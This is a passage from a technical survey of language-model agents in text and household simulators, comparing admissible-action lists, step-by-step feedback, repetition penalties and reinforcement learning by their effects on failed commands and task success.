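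The same model has done far better without a list when the prompt was more helpful. In *StateAct*, Rozanov and Rei (2024) gave it two worked examples of the same type of task and the complete record of the attempt so far. It solved 10% of 134 tasks with ReAct, a common method in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. It solved 46% with their own method, in which the model restates its goal, its location and what it is carrying before each action. That is higher than any success rate Che and colleagues measured, with or without the list. The conditions were easier, since the agent had 50 steps instead of 30 and always wrote its most probable answer instead of sampling. Even so, the 0.02% came from a model with a sparse prompt, and a designer could recover much of the loss without supplying a list.

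### What training changed

Che and colleagues then used GRPO to train the model to predict the next observation. The model received the task, the recent history, the current observation and an action, and reasoned about the action's effect before writing its prediction. A second model converted the prediction and a target observation into vectors. The reward was 1 if the vectors' cosine similarity was above 0.8 and 0 otherwise. Training used about 20,000 recorded steps, with eight predictions per group.

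There were four conditions:

- The untrained model served as the baseline.
- In the second condition, the target was the observation that really came next.
- In the third, the target was a real observation from elsewhere in the data, so it usually had nothing to do with the action.
- In the fourth, a coin flip decided the reward, whatever the model wrote.

None of the training rewarded the model for completing a household task. The table gives the results in ALFWorld. The last column is the share of predictions that another language model judged correct on steps not in the training data.

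| Training | Success with list | Success without | Failed steps with list | Failed steps without | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.48% | 0.02% | 63.28% | 98.38% | 45.75% |
| True observations | 37.30% | 8.95% | 19.35% | 65.32% | 57.00% |
| Mismatched observations | 34.55% | 14.52% | 14.27% | 49.61% | 27.25% |
| Coin flip | 30.41% | 14.34% | 19.50% | 55.73% | 52.75% |

The list lowered the failure rate by 35 to 46 percentage points in every row. It prevented about a third of the untrained model's failures and 65% to 71% of the failures of the three trained models. The share was probably smaller for the untrained model because it often could not copy a command from the list.

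These error rates reflect both how often an agent makes a mistake and whether it recovers, because an agent that keeps repeating one failed command adds a failure at every step. The agents with and without the list also ended up in different situations, so the reductions don't show what share of the same mistakes the list prevented.

Training also partly made up for the missing list. After training on mismatched observations, the model without a list failed less often than the untrained model with one (49.61% against 63.28%) and succeeded slightly more often (14.52% against 11.48%). Without the list, the untrained model solved 1% of tasks at least once in 64 attempts, while the three trained versions solved between 53% and 74%. With the list, the untrained model solved 56%.

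All of this evidence comes from one small model trained to predict, and training on task success could make the list more or less important. A model trained with a list and rewarded for finishing tasks might come to depend on the list, much as the μRTS agents depended on their mask. Training without a list would instead give the model a direct reason to learn which commands fail.

### Better predictions, more failed commands

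Without a list, the model trained on true observations failed on 65% of its steps, while the one trained on mismatched observations failed on only 50% (fifth column). This is the most surprising result in the table, because the second model's predictions were correct less than half as often, and one would expect accurate predictions to help a model avoid commands that do nothing.

Failures were also less common after training on mismatched observations in two other comparisons. In one, Che and colleagues replaced GRPO with a method that trains the model to match the word probabilities of a copy of itself that has been shown the target. Without the list, failures were 71% after training on true observations and 64% after training on mismatched ones. In the other, they used ScienceWorld and tested only without a list, and the rates were 76% and 71%. Fewer failures did not bring more success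 in either comparison. With the matching method, both versions succeeded in just under 5% of attempts, and in ScienceWorld the model trained on true observations did slightly better (1.65% against 1.14%).

Learning correct facts about the kitchen is unlikely to explain the higher failure rate. In a further experiment, Che and colleagues shuffled the rewards within each group of eight predictions, so that good predictions were no more likely to be rewarded than bad ones. Without the list, the failure rates were then 65% with true targets and 53% with mismatched ones. Most of the gap remained, even though neither model was now learning which of its predictions were right.

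Despite the shuffling, true and mismatched targets probably still differ in how often all eight rewards in a group are equal. GRPO learns nothing from such groups, so the two models would have learned from different situations. Chance could also explain the result, since the study reports one result for each condition and its confidence intervals reflect variation between tasks, not between training runs.

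Che and colleagues also found that, without the list, all the trained models mentioned observed objects in their reasoning on 28% to 43% of steps, far more often than the untrained model. This fits the idea that the untrained model failed partly because it did not use the objects' names. But it doesn't explain why the trained models failed at different rates, because the one trained on true observations mentioned objects most often and still failed more than the other two GRPO models.

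The trained models were also more likely to propose an action and then drop it for another. Without the list, this happened on 2.3% of steps after training on true observations, 4.0% after training on mismatched ones and 5.7% after training on coin flips. With 300 steps per condition, that is about 7, 12 and 17 cases. A language model labelled the steps, and a separate review confirmed only 40 of 60 such labels. The evidence that mismatched training helps by making the model reconsider is therefore weak, though the idea is plausible.

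The comparison shows that a designer cannot assume better predictions will make the list unnecessary. A model can predict that a microwave heats an apple and still get the command `heat apple 1 with microwave 1` wrong, or write it when it won't run.

### An outdated command in the prompt

The no-list results have another possible weakness, because one of the eleven templates in the prompt, `put (object) in/on (receptacle)`, may not work in current versions of ALFWorld. Rozanov and Rei report that the December 2024 release replaced this command with `move (object) to (receptacle)`. The prompts in *Cortex* and *LifeMem*, both from autumn 2026, use `move`. Che and colleagues do not state which version they installed.

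The old command already caused errors because it required the literal text `in/on`. The command `put apple 1 in fridge 1` failed, for example, and Rozanov and Rei wrote a small piece of code to correct it. A list from the simulator avoids both this error and mismatches between versions, because the model can copy the wording the installed version uses.

Outdated commands in a prompt can sharply lower an agent's success rate. In *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave ALFWorld agents ten records of earlier successes, written in an older command format than the installed environment used. Qwen2.5-14B solved 20.1% of tasks with these examples in its prompt and 72.4% without them. Correcting the outdated commands changed only 19 of 877 lines and raised success to 82.1%. (About 19 changes would be expected if only the command for placing an object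 had changed, since each record would contain one or two such steps.) Shortening the examples to about 2,000 tokens without correcting them raised success only to 23.1%, so their length was not the main problem.

The drop was smaller for larger models. Qwen2.5-72B's score fell from 87.3% to 69.4% with the uncorrected examples and reached 88.1% with the corrected ones. The score of GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, fell from 78.4% to 59.7%. The old commands probably caused that drop, but there is no result with corrected examples to confirm it.

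The same mistake in the prompt of Che and colleagues could therefore have lowered the no-list scores considerably. The results by task type allow a partial check. Five of ALFWorld's six task types end with placing an object somewhere. In the sixth, the agent has to find an object and examine it under a lamp, which requires neither `put` nor `move`. Removing the list should have made little difference to the lamp tasks if an outdated `put` were the whole problem, but the untrained model's success on them fell from 17.04% to 0.15%. The failure rate of 98% also suggests that `put` was not the whole problem, because most steps in an attempt involve going to places and opening things, and those commands have not changed.

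The check is less clear for the trained models. When the list was removed, the model trained on true observations kept 37% of its success on lamp tasks and 23% of its success on the simplest placing tasks. This is the pattern an outdated command would produce. The model trained on coin flips showed the opposite pattern, keeping 43% of its success on lamp tasks and 60% on the simplest placing tasks.

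The trained models completed many placing tasks without a list, including up to 35% of the simplest type. Either `put` worked in the installed version, or these models had learned `move` from the recorded commands in their training data. A mismatch in the command name may therefore have widened the gap between results with and without a list, but it cannot explain most of the untrained model's sharp drop in performance.

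### Larger models

Larger models can still produce malformed commands. *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models* (Li, Yan and Mortazavi, 2026) tested three much larger models from 2025 on ALFWorld's 134 tasks in unfamiliar rooms, comparing ReAct with three more elaborate methods. ExpeL adds lessons from past attempts to the prompt. ReCAP breaks the task into smaller goals and goes back when one fails. GiG, the paper's own method, keeps track of the objects seen so far, their locations and the situations the agent has been in, so that it can warn the model when it keeps returning to the same situations.

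| Model | ReAct | ExpeL | ReCAP | GiG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 61% | 91% | 89% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No score | 89% | 86% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No score | 75% | 82% | 97% |

Two of the ReAct results are missing because Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 wrote commands that ALFWorld did not recognise and then got stuck repeating invalid actions. Without these scores, readers can't tell how many tasks the two models failed this way, and the comparison leaves out errors that a list or a stricter output format might have prevented.

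Both models solved at least three quarters of the tasks with every other method, so they could write valid ALFWorld commands, and the problem must lie in how they interacted with the ReAct setup. The paper includes its prompt for another environment but not for ALFWorld, so it is unclear whether the ReAct agents had a list. The missing scores are good evidence that capable models can fail on format alone, but they do not show whether a list would have helped.

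Results from the other environment, a cooking simulation called Robotouille, suggest that a list of valid actions might have prevented such errors. Robotouille's prompt includes the valid actions at each step and an instruction to copy one exactly, and the agent receives an error message if it writes anything else. All the methods used the same system prompt. The ReAct agents produced scores with all three models in this environment. On the ordinary version of the tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 92% of attempts, Qwen3-235B in 74% and DeepSeek-R1 in 53%. The list may not account for the whole difference, since the environment and the error messages also differed.

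A list of valid actions did little to improve planning. In a harder version of Robotouille, where food takes time to cook and the agent should do something else in the meantime, success with ReAct fell to 60% for Gemini, 31% for Qwen3 and 16% for DeepSeek-R1. An agent can choose a valid action at every step and still start cooking the patty too late, or fill the only free table with the wrong ingredient.

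Li, Yan and Mortazavi also tried listing the result of each valid action next to the action. The software can compute these results in Robotouille because it knows the rules and can see the whole kitchen, but not in ALFWorld, where closed cabinets hide their contents. Using Qwen3-235B, GiG solved 80% of the ordinary tasks with only this feature switched on and 95% with only examples from past successes, compared with 74% for ReAct. Knowing the immediate effect of every action seems to have helped less than seeing a similar task done well.

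Checking each command before it runs is another way to deal with the remaining failures. *WebOperator* (2025) tested this on web tasks with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. An agent whose set of available actions changed as it worked succeeded in 76 of 155 tasks (49.03%). When the software also filtered out invalid actions, the agent succeeded in 83 (53.55%). The gain of seven tasks could easily be chance.

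### How much room is left for the list

Success rates without a list limit how much a list could add. In Rozanov and Rei's tests, success with their method rose from 46% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to 78% for the 14-billion version and 90% for the 32-billion version. ReAct alone reached 89% with the largest model, so a list could have raised that model's success with ReAct on these tasks by at most about 11 percentage points. The smallest model had room to gain more than 50 points.

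More recent models leave even less room for improvement. *EfficientSkill* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 93.6% on ALFWorld when given a 656-word guide covering search order, other names for objects, and commands that do not work. This result does not isolate the effect of a list, but no change to the prompt could add more than 6.4 points.

An agent can also have a high success rate while issuing many failed commands. Many ALFWorld tasks need fewer than 15 steps and the usual limit is 50, so an agent could waste half its steps on commands that do nothing and still finish. That would matter little in a simulator, but each failed command on a robot or a paid web service takes time or costs money, so a designer would want to know the failure rate as well as the success rate.

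ALFWorld is now too easy to show how much a frontier model gains from a list of admissible commands. A model that has learned ALFWorld's few templates can work out most of these commands from what it has seen. Text adventures such as *Zork I* would be a harder test, because the list also reveals things the description leaves out. None of the studies above tests a frontier model on such a game both with and without the list. The narrowing gap in ALFWorld is a poor guide to the result of such a test, since a better command of the grammar would not lead a model to push the rug in *Zork I*.

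## How does grounding in observations change error rates?

Agents issue far fewer commands that fail outright when they see the result of each action before choosing the next. *SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on a hundred cooking tasks in a simulated kitchen. When the model wrote each plan in advance, the plans averaged 1.75 failed commands. When it saw the result of every step, the average fell to 0.06, but unreported mistakes, such as leaving the stove on, rose from 1.11 per plan to 1.98.

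### Planning in advance and planning step by step

A planner that works in advance writes all its commands before it acts. If the task is to put a cool apple in the microwave and the apple is in a closed cabinet, the planner has to guess which cabinet. A planner that works step by step can open one cabinet, see that it is empty, and try the next.

Errors also accumulate in a plan that nobody corrects. If each of 20 commands has a 95% chance of working, independently of the others, the whole plan works only $0.95^{20} \approx 36\%$ of the time. If the agent notices each failure and can retry once with the same chance of success, the figure rises to $0.9975^{20} \approx 95\%$. Real failures are rarely independent, though. A command that failed because the microwave was closed will fail again if repeated, so the agent has to use its observations to choose a different one.

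A planner can receive observations through a separate network that rates which actions are possible in the current scene, or as text in the language model's prompt. Two robot planners from 2022, SayCan and Inner Monologue, established these approaches. Their language models are long outdated, but later systems still build on both designs.

### SayCan: usefulness times feasibility

*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) introduced SayCan, the first well-known planner of this kind, for a one-armed mobile robot in an office kitchen. The robot had a library of short skills, each with a description such as "find a sponge" or "pick up the apple". People gave it requests in everyday language, such as "I spilled my drink, can you help?" A language model on its own might suggest a vacuum cleaner, which this robot could not use and the kitchen might not contain.

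SayCan rates every skill in two ways:

- **Usefulness.** The language model, Google's PaLM with 540 billion parameters, gives the probability $p(\ell_\pi \mid i)$ that the description $\ell_\pi$ of skill $\pi$ comes next in an answer to the instruction $i$. GLAM later scored commands in the same way.
- **Feasibility.** A value function gives the probability $p(c_\pi \mid s, \ell_\pi)$ that the robot will complete the skill if it starts from the current state $s$, which it judges mainly from the camera image.

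The second number comes from reinforcement learning and, like a Q-value, estimates future reward. If the reward is 1 for completing the skill and 0 otherwise, with no discount for time, the expected total reward is the probability of success.

The robot carries out the skill with the highest product:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; p(c_\pi \mid s, \ell_\pi)\; p(\ell_\pi \mid i).$$

The product makes sense if a failed skill never makes progress and a successful skill makes progress with the probability the language model assigns.

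Suppose someone asks for an apple while the robot is in a corridor with no apple in view. With invented numbers, and only three of the skills, the ratings might look like this:

| Skill | Usefulness | Feasibility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the apple | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Find an apple | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.315 |
| Go to the table | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 |

Based on the language model's ratings alone, the top skill would be picking up an apple that isn't there. The product is higher for finding one first. The software then adds "find an apple" to the prompt and rates all the skills again. With an apple now in view, the feasibility of picking it up might be 0.85, and that skill would be rated highest. The cycle ends when the highest-rated option is "done".

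If every feasibility rating were 0 or 1, multiplying it by the usefulness rating would amount to choosing the admissible action that the language model rates most useful. Graded ratings let the robot choose a reliable skill over a doubtful one, but they can also favour an easy skill that is barely relevant. For example, a skill rated 0.05 for usefulness and 0.95 for feasibility scores 0.0475, slightly more than the 0.045 for a skill rated 0.50 and 0.09.

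The feasibility ratings did not always describe the controller that moved the arm. Ahn and colleagues took the ratings from reinforcement learning, run mostly in simulation, even though controllers that imitated human operators succeeded more often than those trained by reinforcement learning.

SayCan was tested on 101 instructions in a mock kitchen. Three people judged each plan, and it counted as correct if two of them agreed it would fulfil the request. Eleven of the instructions tested whether the planner took account of the current situation. For example, "Put the coke on the counter" needs a different plan if the robot is already holding the can.

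| Planner | Correct plans, all 101 instructions | Correct plans, 11 situation-dependent instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Language model and value functions | 84% | 64% |
| Language model's ratings alone | 67% | 18% |
| Free text matched to the nearest skill | 74% | 36% |

The value functions halved the share of wrong plans, from 33% to 16%. The largest gain was on the situation-dependent instructions, where the number of correct plans rose from two to seven, though there were only eleven such instructions. On 15 instructions that spelled out what to do, such as "Move the rice chips to the far counter", 93% of plans were correct with or without the value functions. One would expect this pattern if the value functions contributed knowledge of the scene and little else.

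The comparison covers only the plans, not how well the robot would have carried them out without value functions. The full system completed 74% of requests in the mock kitchen and 60% in a real one, although its plans were almost as good in the real kitchen (81%).

Ahn and colleagues attribute 65% of the errors to the language model and 35% to the value functions. On long tasks, the model often ended the task too early, for instance after the robot had brought only one of two objects. A feasibility rating can't correct this error because stopping is always feasible.

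### Inner Monologue: telling the planner what happened

SayCan's value functions took observations of the scene as input, but its language model did not. The software added each chosen skill to the prompt whether or not the skill had succeeded. If a can slipped out of the gripper, the prompt still listed "pick up the coke can" as a completed step, so the model was unlikely to suggest it again.

After each step, *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) added the missing information to the prompt as text: whether the last action had succeeded, which objects were in view, or both. The rest of the system stayed the same, and the language model needed no extra training.

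In one test, a robot arm at a table had to finish a stack of three blocks or sort fruit from bottles. The researchers added random errors of a few millimetres to its movements so that it would sometimes miss. Each version made ten attempts at each task.

| What the language model could read | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Objects in view, once at the start | 20% |
| Objects in view, after every step | 45% |
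| Whether each action succeeded | 40% |
| Both, after every step | 90% |

Without updated object lists, the planner left out objects that had been hidden behind others at the start, and without success reports it did not retry when the arm missed. Each version had only 20 attempts, but a rise from 4 successes to 18 is too large for chance to explain.

In the kitchen, Huang and colleagues added feedback to SayCan, and in some attempts people deliberately made the robot's actions fail. Across all attempts, SayCan succeeded 30.8% of the time without feedback, 48.7% with success reports, and 60.4% with both kinds of feedback. When people interfered, SayCan without feedback failed every task that involved drawers or moving around the kitchen. With both kinds of feedback, it completed 44% of the drawer tasks and 75% of the tasks that involved moving around. Feedback also raised success on every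 type of task when nobody interfered.

A person watching the scene supplied the object reports in the kitchen, so the 60.4% does not include mistakes an automatic object detector would make. The success reports came from a trained classifier, which could also be wrong. A false report of failure leads to an unnecessary retry, but a false report of success is worse because the planner then continues as if it were still holding something it had dropped. The planner also sometimes proposed skills for objects that were not in the scene, even when the feedback was correct.

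### What step-by-step feedback misses

Lu and colleagues repeated the comparison with a much newer model and found a side effect that the 2022 experiments could not have shown. Their simulated kitchen has 77 actions and 262 objects, and it tracks facts that most simulators don't, such as which surfaces have touched raw meat.

The error rates cover two kinds of failure. An *immediate failure* is a command that names an unknown action or object, or whose precondition does not hold, so the term includes both malformed and inadmissible actions. A *latent failure* produces no error message but leaves the food or the kitchen in a bad state. For example, an agent that slices raw chicken and then cuts salad vegetables on the same unwashed board contaminates the salad, even though every command works.

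The table shows GPT-5.4's results with four methods, including ReAct.

| Method | Immediate failures per plan | Latent failures per plan | Plans with no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole plan in advance | 1.75 | 1.11 | 13% |
| Inner Monologue's method, step by step | 0.28 | 1.91 | 15% |
| ReAct, step by step | 0.06 | 1.98 | 10% |
| Whole plan in advance, with a checklist | 0.47 | 0.34 | 54% |

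ReAct removed 97% of the immediate failures but produced slightly fewer flawless plans than the model did without feedback. Lu and colleagues explain that the kitchen gives no signal when a latent failure occurs, and that the extra actions an agent takes while correcting itself create more opportunities for one. The missing signal explains why feedback didn't reduce latent failures. The extra actions are a plausible reason they increased, but the averages alone can't confirm it.

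The last row doesn't show that planning in advance is better than planning step by step, because its prompt also includes a checklist. Before each step, the model is instructed to check what it is holding, which containers are open, whether the action's preconditions hold, and whether the step creates a hazard. The prompt lists several of the hazards that the benchmark counts, such as using one cutting board for raw meat and vegetables. GPT-5.4 also ran at its high reasoning setting with this prompt and at its low setting for the ordinary plans. An agent with both the checklist and the observations might well do best, but the study did not include one.

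When the model was given only the checklist's instructions for keeping track of the situation, immediate failures fell from 1.75 to 0.69 and latent failures stayed at about 1.1. With only the hazard checks, latent failures fell by half and immediate failures hardly changed (1.57). Knowing the state of the kitchen helps the model give executable commands, but the model also has to think about contamination to avoid spreading it.

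In the plans that six models wrote in advance, most immediate failures came from losing track of the agent's physical limits. The prompt states that the agent can hold only one object at a time, but the models failed to apply this rule over a long sequence of steps. For example, they had the agent grab an egg while it was holding a bowl. They also had it slice a lemon without picking up the knife. Other failures included opening a fridge that was already open and trying to chop a liquid.

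Invented objects and actions made up only a small share of the errors. That may be partly because the prompt lists every object in the kitchen with its name, number and location. An ALFWorld agent has to discover these details, so it has more chances to get them wrong.

These results date from March 2026, and several of the models ran with little or no reasoning before answering. The results are therefore better evidence of which mistakes feedback catches than of how often the best current models make those mistakes.

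### Tasks that don't fit the room

The recipes in *SIMMER* always suit the kitchen. Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *HEAL*, tested what language models do when the instruction and the scene disagree. They took tasks from two household simulators, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR, and introduced four kinds of mismatch:

- **Extra object.** The instruction mentions something that isn't there. For example, it says to put books on a shelf without bumping into the printer, in a room with no printer.
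- **Missing object.** The scene lacks something that the task requires, such as the washing machine in a laundry task.
- **Renamed object.** The scene lists a "pail" where the instruction says "bucket".
- **Unrelated scene.** All the objects come from a different task, so nothing the agent needs is present.

The models turned each instruction into formal goals, such as "the soap is inside the washing machine", instead of issuing commands. Other software would then plan how to reach those goals. Chakraborty and colleagues counted how many of the objects in the goals were absent from the scene. The table gives the percentages in VirtualHome for five of the models.

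| Model | Unchanged task | Extra object | Missing object | Renamed object | Unrelated scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 3.7 | 25.6 | 20.4 | 17.0 | 38.5 |
| GPT-4o | 1.0 | 2.9 | 7.6 | 22.6 | 36.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.1 | 2.2 | 16.6 | 31.0 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 0.6 | 22.4 | 5.7 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 6.0 |

All five models rarely named absent objects when the task suited the scene, so an ordinary benchmark would have missed most of these errors. For most of the models, errors were most common when the scene was unrelated to the task. Reasoning did not consistently reduce errors. Switching it off in Gemini 2.5 Flash lowered the error rate on unrelated scenes to 18.4% but raised it on renamed objects to 12.7%.

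Some errors are more serious than others. A goal of not touching a printer that doesn't exist is harmless but still counts as an error. Writing "bucket" for "pail" shows that the model interpreted the scene correctly, but software that needs exact names would reject the goal. Chakraborty and colleagues describe renaming as the mildest mismatch overall, though it was the worst for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the second worst for GPT-4o.

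An admissible-action list would help with renamed objects, since the model could copy the right name. It would help much less when the task is impossible and the agent should stop. If the list doesn't include a way to stop, the agent has to pick something else, and it may substitute one object for another. In *HEAL*, one model set the goal of turning on the shower when the scene had no washing machine, and a model asked to pick up a cat that wasn't there decided to pick up some clothes. Neither goal names an absent object, so neither counts as a hallucination.

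Feedback reduced the errors, especially when it was specific. When the scene was unrelated to the task, Llama 3 8B included 66% of the missing objects in its goals. General advice to correct the answer lowered this to 59%, and naming the absent objects lowered it to 25%. ALFWorld's "Nothing happens" message is closer to the general advice, because it doesn't identify the error.

### Errors from camera images

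In most of these tests, the agent receives an accurate text description of the scene. A robot has to extract one from camera images, which adds another source of error. Chakraborty and colleagues measured this in a small test of three models that accept images and have 7 to 12 billion parameters. They used only the mismatch in which the instruction mentions an object missing from the scene. The table gives the percentage of these objects that appeared in the models' goals.

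| Model | Image only | Text only | Image and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL 7B | 31.8 | 30.3 | 24.4 |
| Llama Vision 11B | 46.9 | 41.5 | 36.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 36.7 | 33.0 | 24.1 |

The models' error rates were 1.5 to 5.4 percentage points higher with only an image than with only text. They made nearly as many errors when they could read exactly what was in the room, so most of the errors were not due to vision. Every model did better with both sources, perhaps because it could check the text against the image. All three models are small and from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the gap may be different for current models.

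Perception errors can lower a robot's success rate much more when it also has to act on what it sees. The 2020 ALFWorld agent succeeded less than half as often when it had to recognise objects and navigate by itself, although navigation errors account for part of that drop. In SayCan, a third of the errors came from value functions that gave wrong estimates for the scene.

### Actions that work but get nowhere

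An *executable* action is the same as an admissible one. A *productive* action is executable and also brings the agent closer to its goal or gives it new information. An agent that keeps walking between the fridge and the microwave issues only executable commands but never finishes its task. An agent that repeats a failed command is also stuck in a loop, but its commands are neither executable nor productive.

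Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, trained an agent to avoid both kinds of loop with one simple penalty. Whenever an action produces an observation that the agent has already received in the same attempt, the agent loses a small amount $c$:

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{task}} - \begin{cases} c & \text{if } o_{t+1} \in \{o_1, \ldots, o_t\},\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

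where $r_t^{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary reward and the $o$'s are the observations. An attempt with $L$ observations, of which $n$ are different, costs $c\,(L - n)$ in total.

The agent also learns about preconditions from the penalty, even though the software never checks any. ALFWorld returns the same message for every failed command, so the agent can fail once per attempt without penalty, but each later failure incurs a penalty of $c$, even if the command is different. In WebShop, clicking on something that isn't on the page leaves the page unchanged, so the agent is penalized for that too.

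Dupty and colleagues set $c$ to 1/40 of the reward for success. As with the penalties in μRTS, the size of the penalty affected the results. At 1/10 of the reward, training became unstable, and at 1/100 the agent did no better than without a penalty.

In one example, the task was to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine. An agent trained with the penalty did this in eight steps. An agent trained without it picked up the mug, went to the sink, and then kept issuing the command to go where it already was. It received "Nothing happens" on 31 of its 50 steps. The penalty would have applied to 30 of those steps and subtracted $30/40$, or three quarters of the reward for success.

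The penalty also applies to some useful steps. An agent that has already looked at a closed fridge and returns to cool a mug would probably read the same sentence again and be penalized, even though the step is necessary. A small penalty makes this tolerable, since the reward for finishing the task is 40 times as large. The method also depends on the environment describing the same situation in the same words. If an online shop printed the time on every page, every observation would look new.

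All the experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from 2024, with the admissible-action list in its prompt. Dupty and colleagues first compared their agent with one they trained with GiGPO, a method related to GRPO that also compares actions taken from the same state. In ALFWorld, invalid actions (malformed or inadmissible) fell from 4.08% to 2.79%. Repetitive actions, where either the action or the resulting observation had already occurred in the attempt, fell from 45.31% to 11.53%. In WebShop, where attempts last only about five steps, repetition hardly changed (43.25% against 40.83%).

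The drop in repetition is much better supported than the drop in invalid actions. In a second evaluation on 128 attempts in familiar rooms, repeated observations fell from 16.7% to 8.7%. But the agent with the penalty took actions whose preconditions were met slightly less often than the GiGPO agent did (97.4% of actions against 98.0%). In unfamiliar rooms it did so slightly more often (97.3% against 96.7%). It also succeeded more often, on 95.3% of attempts against 89.1% in familiar rooms and 94.5% against 82.8% in unfamiliar ones. Attempts were much shorter in the second evaluation than in the first (14.7 steps against 32.3 for GiGPO), and the paper doesn't explain why.

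These two agents also learned by different methods, so the penalty is not the only possible cause. A further experiment isolates its effect by comparing two agents trained with PPO under settings that were identical except for the penalty. Both trained for 100 steps instead of the usual 300. The table shows how they then performed in familiar rooms.

| Measure | No penalty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
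| Success rate | 39.1% | 57.8% |
| Actions whose preconditions were met | 68.0% | 82.4% |
| Violations after the first, per attempt | 9.87 | 4.65 |
| Next action admissible after a violation | 47.2% | 59.9% |
| Repeated observations | 59.3% | 37.0% |
| Attempts in which the agent found the object it needed | 76.6% | 87.5% |

The results in unfamiliar rooms were similar. Here the penalty clearly improved both kinds of behaviour, although each column comes from a single training run and the agents were still early in training. The GiGPO agent learned to meet its preconditions about 98% of the time without any such penalty, so much of the benefit for admissibility may be faster learning. The reduction in loops persisted in the fully trained agent.

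An agent can avoid repetition and still fail. When the fully trained agent failed a task, it usually spent its remaining steps looking at new places, and only 27% of its observations were repeats, compared with 72% in GiGPO's failed attempts. Exploring new places is better than repeating old ones because a longer search might succeed, but the penalty gives the agent no information about which unexplored place is relevant.

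### Learning to avoid failed commands without a list

Agents can also learn from failed commands without a list of admissible actions or a penalty for failure. In *Unleashing Embodied Task Planning Ability in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning*, Fei, Ji and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B this way and called the result Embodied Planner-R1. The only reward was 1 for completing a task and 0 otherwise. The model made five attempts at each task, with up to 30 steps per attempt, and a variant of GRPO compared the results.

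The model's prompt gave action templates, such as `open (receptacle)`, instead of a list of admissible actions. It also gave a few rules. In ALFWorld, these included that the agent could hold only one object at a time and that "Nothing happens" means the last action was invalid. The prompt also included a record of the attempt so far and a `done` action, which the agent could use when it thought a task was finished or impossible. The impossible tasks in *HEAL* call for such an action.

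In ScienceWorld, actions that the environment rejected almost disappeared within the first 50 training steps, and the average attempt shrank from 20 steps to about 12.5. The pattern in ALFWorld was similar. A penalty for rejected actions was unnecessary because each one used up one of the 30 steps allowed per attempt. An agent that wastes many steps is less likely to finish, so attempts with fewer rejected actions tend to earn more reward.

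This evidence has two limitations. The counts come from training, and Fei and colleagues do not report a rate of invalid actions for the test tasks. They also ran ScienceWorld in its easy mode, in which containers are already open and the agent can teleport between rooms, so the agent has fewer preconditions to learn. The model also learned in the normal mode, but took about twice as long to reach the same reward.

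The success rates on test tasks suggest that what the model learned in training carried over. Averaged over familiar and unfamiliar rooms, the trained model completed 97.8% of ALFWorld tasks, so a list could have added at most about two percentage points. Before training, it completed 31%, far more than the same model did without a list in Che and colleagues' experiment, where the prompt kept a shorter record of the attempt.

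Fei and colleagues' result also contrasts with Che and colleagues' finding that better predictions of observations did not lead to fewer failed commands. Training a model to predict what a command would do does not penalize it for choosing a bad one. Embodied Planner-R1 learned from the results of its own choices, and its failed commands nearly disappeared. This difference in training is the simplest explanation for the contrast, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to prove it.

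## Where does the list come from outside a simulator?

Outside a simulator, a list of admissible actions is usually an estimate. Jericho can test thousands of commands by trying each one and undoing it, but a robot cannot undo a dropped glass, and a live service may not let an agent take back a payment. An admissible action can also do damage. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that has to put a bowl in a microwave and finds a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. Putting the metal bowl in the microwave is admissible because it fits, but doing so could ruin the microwave or start a fire.

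Designers can write the list of actions in advance. *CoFineLLM* (2025), a training method for robot planners, builds its list by combining the robot's skills with the objects it can use them on. Such a list contains no malformed actions, but it doesn't change when the robot picks something up or a door closes. To estimate which actions are possible at a given moment, an agent needs a model of human behaviour, a model of the environment, or experience of what has failed.

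### Candidates from human play

In *Keep CALM and Explore*, Yao, Rao and colleagues (2020) trained the language model GPT-2 to predict what a person would type next in a text adventure. They used 426 transcripts, covering 590 games, from a group that meets to play such games, and left out the games they used for testing. The trained model, CALM, reads the last two observations and the command between them, then generates the 30 commands to which it assigns the highest probability. DRRN, a value-learning network, ranks these commands as it would rank the entries on Jericho's list, and it is the only one of the two models that learns from the game's score.

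Yao and colleagues compared the candidates with the true lists along a winning walkthrough of each of 28 Jericho games. *Recall*, the share of admissible actions that appear among the candidates, averaged about 30% with 15 candidates and 40% with 30. *Precision*, the share of candidates that are admissible, fell as the number of candidates grew. In a state with ten admissible actions, 40% recall means that four of the 30 candidates are admissible, so precision is 13%.

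Low recall did less harm than one might expect, because many entries on Jericho's list are useless. People never type `throw egg at sword`, so CALM doesn't propose it, and DRRN doesn't spend time learning that it is worthless. The table shows average scores on the 28 games as a share of the maximum.

| Agent | Use of Jericho's list | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| NAIL | None | 5.6% |
| CALM with DRRN | None | 9.4% |
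| KG-A2C | During training | 10.8% |
| DRRN | Every step | 13.0% |

Yao and colleagues report a 69% improvement over NAIL, the best earlier agent that didn't use the list. On eight games, CALM with DRRN also beat both agents that used the list. The ranking was essential, since an agent that picked at random from CALM's candidates scored only 1.8%. The score was 5.6% with ten candidates and between 9.2% and 9.6% with 20, 30 or 40.

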